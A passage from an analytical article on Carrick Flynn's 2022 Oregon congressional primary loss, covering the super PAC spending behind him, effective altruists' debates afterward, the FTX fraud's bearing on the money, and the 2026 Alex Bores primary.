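Willamette Week also blamed Flynn's loss on the PAC's advertising in the final weeks. Salinas was running an ad about abortion rights when news broke on 2 May that the Supreme Court was preparing to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Protect Our Future answered with an ad about Flynn's late mother, who was forced into a care home when she became pregnant, and suffered abuse. The newspaper found this ad confusing and thought the attacks on Salinas did nothing to help Flynn. These events may explain Salinas's wide margin but probably didn't decide the race, since her campaign's poll had her ahead on 2 and 3 May, before the *Roe* news could have had much effect and a week before the attack ads began.

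Salinas began airing ads around 20 April, between the two polls, and BOLD PAC's money helped voters hear about her. In a March summary, West's pollster had suggested that both Salinas and West could overtake Flynn if voters learned about their lives and careers. Flynn had led because he was the only candidate many people had heard of, and he lost that lead once they had heard of others.

This also explains why Flynn's lack of local ties mattered so much. The other candidate whose name voters recognized was a legislator endorsed by unions, environmental groups and their local newspaper. Flynn, according to Willamette Week, had not even tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. Advertising could not give him supporters in the district who knew him and would vouch for him, and even the mayor who praised him in the PAC's ad had never met him in person.

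BOLD PAC, which backed Salinas, spent less than a tenth of what Protect Our Future did. Its money seems to have helped her beat Flynn because she already had endorsements and a record, and lacked only airtime.

### What other primaries suggest

Flynn's loss seems surprising given research on money in primaries. In a 2017 study, political scientist Adam Bonica found that early fundraising strongly predicted who would win contested primaries. He suggested that this was because candidates who raise little in their first 90 days tend to drop out, while those who raise a lot attract further help from professional political organizations. One reader of the study estimated that Flynn had about 90% of the money in the race, and that Bonica's model would have given him about an 85% chance of winning.

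That estimate is doubtful. If Flynn's side had spent 90% of the money, everyone else together would have spent about $1.5 million, but Reynolds alone put in $2.7 million. More importantly, Bonica studied money that candidates raised for their own campaigns. Flynn's lead was much smaller on that measure. He had raised $830,000 by the end of March, and Salinas had raised $520,000 by early May.

The difference matters because, as Bonica pointed out, donors may give to candidates who already look likely to win. If so, early money predicts victory partly because it reflects the judgment of many people who know the candidate. Ten million dollars from one donor in the Bahamas did not reflect what Oregonians thought. Flynn's defeat is therefore weak evidence against Bonica's finding, and even a correct 85% forecast would fail about one time in seven.

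Protect Our Future did better with some of its other candidates while spending much less. It spent nearly $1 million on Jasmine Crockett, a Texas state representative running for Congress for the first time. She easily led the first round of her primary in March, won the runoff a week after Flynn lost, and later won the seat. But Crockett already held office and was a favorite of progressives, so she might well have won without the PAC.

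Even a candidate who held local office could lose with the PAC's support. ProPublica's listing shows that the PAC bought television ads in August for Joshua Lafazan, a county legislator on Long Island, who lost his primary a few days later.

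## What people concluded from the defeat, 2022 to 2026

Flynn's supporters began arguing about the result before officials had finished counting the votes. Much of the argument took place on the EA Forum, where Snyder-Beattie had posted his appeal in February.

### Was second place encouraging?

Daniel Eth, who had donated the legal maximum to Flynn, gave an optimistic reading of the defeat in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022). He argued that Flynn came second of nine despite handicaps that a better-prepared candidate could avoid, such as having few local allies and little practice at talking like a politician. Eth saw no comparable advantages unique to Flynn, so he expected later effective altruist candidates to do better if they first spent years in local politics. He guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance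 of reaching Congress if they did this.

But Flynn did have one rare advantage, more than $10 million of advertising. Eth evidently assumed later candidates could have that too.

Eth made a better case that political experience mattered. Bankman-Fried had backed other candidates that spring, all with more experience than Flynn. Opponents also called them tools of crypto, mostly to little effect. Eth doubted that the amount of money explained the difference, arguing that people react to $2 million much as they do to $10 million. One reader replied that the amount mattered less than the share from a single donor, which was nearly all the money for Flynn, and that the record total attracted national reporters. Flynn differed from the other candidates in both experience and funding, so his race can't show which mattered more.

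The journalist Matthew Yglesias put more weight on bad luck. He thought Salinas was the only Hispanic Democrat with a realistic chance of joining the House that year, which gave BOLD PAC an unusual reason to spend on her. He suggested that Flynn's advertising might have gone unanswered and worked against another state legislator. Another reader replied that BOLD PAC spent nothing until 21 April, apparently in response to House Majority PAC, and doubted that its share, about a tenth of the outside spending, could have produced a two-to-one result. That seems right, but Yglesias's practical advice, which was to have more candidates in more races even if each got less super PAC money, doesn't depend on the luck theory.

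Eth also thought that the information gained might prove worth more than the race had cost, but it was probably worth far less than $12 million. One critic found most of the same lessons in ten minutes of searching online for tips on running for Congress. Defenders rightly answered that the campaign's staff had learned things they could not have found online, such as how many people would turn up to make calls, but the staff would have learned the same things from a much cheaper race. Readers of Snyder-Beattie's appeal had already raised the main lesson, the value of a local reputation, in February.

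### Was electing someone the right aim?

A local Democratic organizer, whose group had sponsored a forum with Flynn, wrote that he "remained an enigma to the voters" even when three of his ads ran in an hour of television. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programs that saved children's lives, and people asked her what he had actually done. She thought his donors cared about pandemics while voters had many needs, and Salinas had a record on health care, education and gun safety. She believed the individual donors' money would have been much more effective if they had used it to interest Salinas in pandemic preparedness.

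Other readers weren't sure. The original case for Flynn was that the pandemic plan lacked a champion in Congress, and one more sympathizer would not fix that. Salinas would also be just as junior as Flynn would have been. When a reader asked whether lobbying worked better than electing an ally, the organizer said both were valuable. She also recommended spending time with committee chairs, who control the agenda, which is a stronger suggestion than her first one.

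In July, another critic on the forum argued against trying to put effective altruists in Congress at all, partly on the grounds that Flynn could have achieved little there. Of the 101 new representatives in the last full Congress, only 14 had been the primary sponsor of a bill that passed. The most likely obstacle to the pandemic plan was the filibuster in the Senate, where Flynn would have had no vote. Forecasters also gave Republicans an 87% chance of winning the House, and they later won it.

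The critic also argued that the effective altruism movement would suffer if many of its members ran for Congress. Members of Congress vote on everything, not only on pandemics, and most effective altruists live in districts that only a Democrat can win, so the movement would become a faction of the Democratic Party. It would lose Republican help on issues that so far had no organized opponents, and every rival candidate would have a reason to attack it. The critic thought effective altruists should instead try to influence people already in office.

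The point about junior members is a good reason not to expect quick success, but Snyder-Beattie had argued that even a 1-in-500 chance of eventually passing the plan would be worth a lot. The critic also conceded that members influence many policies besides the ones they sponsor. The worry about becoming a faction is a weak objection to electing one person but a much stronger one to Eth's hope that many would run.

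### Did enthusiasm discourage criticism?

In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022), Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that individual effective altruists had given Flynn's campaign about $900,000. He thought the donations were reasonable but disliked how people had decided to make them. Prominent effective altruists announced that they had given the maximum, and others followed within a day of Snyder-Beattie's appeal. Stein-Perlman saw little discussion of how much an additional dollar would improve Flynn's chances.

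When a reader asked for his own estimate, he guessed that each dollar raised the chance of winning a race with this much money by about one in 500 million, but said he would need to look at studies to be comfortable with any figure. Snyder-Beattie's numbers imply one in 50 million, ten times as much. Both figures were rough estimates, but donors would have benefited from seeing the disagreement before they gave.

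During the campaign, one forum member warned that people would hold back unfavorable evidence. After the vote, a volunteer who had donated the maximum admitted to doing so. The volunteer had noticed the hostile press coverage and the shortage of local helpers. A late appeal for volunteers had cited a poll that put Flynn only 4 points behind Salinas, but left out that 26% of voters viewed him unfavorably, compared with 7% for her. The volunteer said nothing, mainly for fear that the media would pick up the criticism.

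One early donor doubted that self-censorship was common. He thought most potential critics had lacked the time or a good enough argument, and that a well-written case against donating would have been popular. He asked anyone who had kept quiet to tell him, and one person did. Some people had also criticized the campaign openly from the start. Some self-censorship did happen, but the evidence for it comes from very few people.

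### Objections to the methods

Readers disagreed about whether the spending was wrong in principle. One thought it was immoral to try to buy a seat in a democracy, but fine to raise money to tell voters about a candidate. Another saw nothing undemocratic in what had happened, because Flynn took a risk and Oregon voters chose someone they preferred.

People could object to the misleading ads about Salinas whatever they thought about money in politics, and several forum members who were otherwise sympathetic to the campaign condemned them. One suspected that consultants had made the ads without much supervision. After the May filings revealed who had paid for Justice Unites Us, a critic called the whole effort "neither effective nor altruistic". The organizer added that the attacks would make a Republican more likely to win in November, which was a real risk given how close that race turned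 out to be.

### The bet in numbers

One defender of the spending estimated that it cost $60 million per expected House seat, meaning the average cost of each seat gained if someone made the same bet many times. He based this on $13 million of spending and an 80% chance of winning the general election. He took Flynn's 30% chance of winning the primary from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and assumed it would have been 5% without the money. Those figures actually work out to $65 million.

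The table illustrates the same method, using the $12.2 million that Protect Our Future spent on the race, including canvassing and ads against Salinas. The cost per expected nomination is that spending divided by the increase in Flynn's chance of becoming the nominee, though nobody knows the real increase.

| Assumed rise in the chance of nomination | Cost per expected nomination | Cost per expected seat, if the general election is a coin flip |
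|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $122 million | $244 million |
| 20 percentage points | $61 million | $122 million |
| 50 percentage points | $24 million | $49 million |

Readers disputed the assumed rise. One thought Flynn's heavy defeat showed that his chance had been nearer 10% than 30%. Another suspected that Flynn's fans had inflated the forecast. The defender found this frustrating, since it is easy to dismiss the best available forecast once the result is known. He had a point, because a candidate with a 30% chance usually loses. But Flynn lost by two to one, which is some evidence that the forecast was too high.

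A better objection was that the PAC could have spent much less than $13 million. One reader suggested that $3 million might have bought most of the improvement. The polls are consistent with this, because Flynn's support did not grow after March. The first few million dollars may have been worth spending even if the rest was not.

The 80% for the general election also looks too high. The forum user alexrichard pointed out in November that forecasters had given Flynn almost the same odds of winning the seat as of winning the nomination. Salinas then won the seat by only 2.4 points, and alexrichard concluded that Flynn would probably have lost. Her margin can't establish that, but it makes a 50% chance of Flynn winning a more reasonable assumption than near-certainty.

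Finally, the defender argued that the spending sent a signal. Politicians who saw a donor risk $13 million on an unknown candidate might take up pandemic prevention in the hope of similar help. Someone involved in vetting candidates for Guarding Against Pandemics thought the signal had already helped the group's other campaigns, though it would be useful only as long as the donor had money.

### FTX's collapse and the source of the money

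FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Prosecutors described a scheme by Sam Bankman-Fried to take money from FTX customers' accounts and spend it on political donations, among other things (CNN, 2024). The federal appeals court accepted this when it upheld his conviction in June 2026. The judges wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" and listed political contributions among the things he bought with customer funds (Neumeister, 2026).

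That finding covers Bankman-Fried's political giving in general and does not identify which dollars paid for Flynn's ads. Still, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) found that he had wired Protect Our Future at least $27 million that year, which was most of its money. Some of that money likely belonged to FTX's customers. None of this implicates Flynn, who did not control the PAC and had lost his race six months before the fraud came to light.

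Some groups that had taken money from FTX or its executives paid it back to the bankrupt company's estate:

- House Majority PAC returned $6 million, the amount of Bankman-Fried's gift in April 2022. A court filing of December 2024 listed the repayment, according to The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations*.
- Two other Democratic super PACs, Future Forward and Women Vote, refunded more than $4.4 million in February 2025. Shaw (2025) reported that they did so only after pressure from the Justice Department.
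- FTX agreed in July 2025 to drop its lawsuits against six mostly Republican-aligned groups, according to NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions*.

It is unclear whether Protect Our Future returned any money, and it probably had little left after its spending in 2022. Candidates can return donations, but Carolyn Bourdeaux, a Georgia congresswoman who lost her primary to McBath, told the Associated Press that super PAC spending was "not something they can refund".

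The fraud also changes the ethics of the spending. Its defenders in May 2022 asked whether the money could have done more good elsewhere, and they naturally assumed it was Bankman-Fried's to give. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the appeals court held that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, his trading firm, even if he sincerely believed he could return it. If customers' money paid for the ads, no estimate of the good Flynn might do in Congress could justify spending it.

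Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week as that ruling, as reported in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. As of early December 2026, the conviction stood.

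### Alex Bores and the 2026 primaries

Some of Flynn's donors returned to politics a few years later and tried to choose candidates differently. One wrote in June 2026 that his main lesson from Flynn was to find out early whether a candidate appealed to voters, and that having already won local office was a very valuable sign. He was therefore glad that Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, was already a state assemblyman. He donated to Bores, whose chance of winning was 42% on a prediction market at the time.

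Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher was also a state assemblyman, so having won an election before did not set Bores apart from him. Checking whether candidates have won before may still be a good way to rule out weak ones, and a defeat at 42% is no surprise.

Like Flynn, Bores ran in a crowded Democratic primary with millions of dollars behind him from technology donors, but in his case the money came because he had written legislation to regulate AI. A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president and other investors, had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic, a rival AI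 company, had spent more than $10 million supporting him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) put the two networks' final spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million.

That total is larger than what Protect Our Future spent in Oregon, but the two can't be compared directly, because much of the New York money paid for attacks on Bores. Flynn's backers outspent everyone else and still lost. In New York, spending by each side partly offset the other's, so Bores's defeat is weaker evidence about whether a candidate can win with one-sided support. AI was also the reason for the fight over Bores, while it hardly came up in Flynn's race.

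The 2026 results are also relevant to Eth's comparison with Bankman-Fried's more successful candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs that boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor's high success rate may therefore mean only that the donor picked favorites, and some of Protect Our Future's other candidates may have won because they were already favored.

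Crypto money did better in primaries. White counted $48.5 million in industry spending on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. Flynn's defeat doesn't show that outside money always fails in such races.
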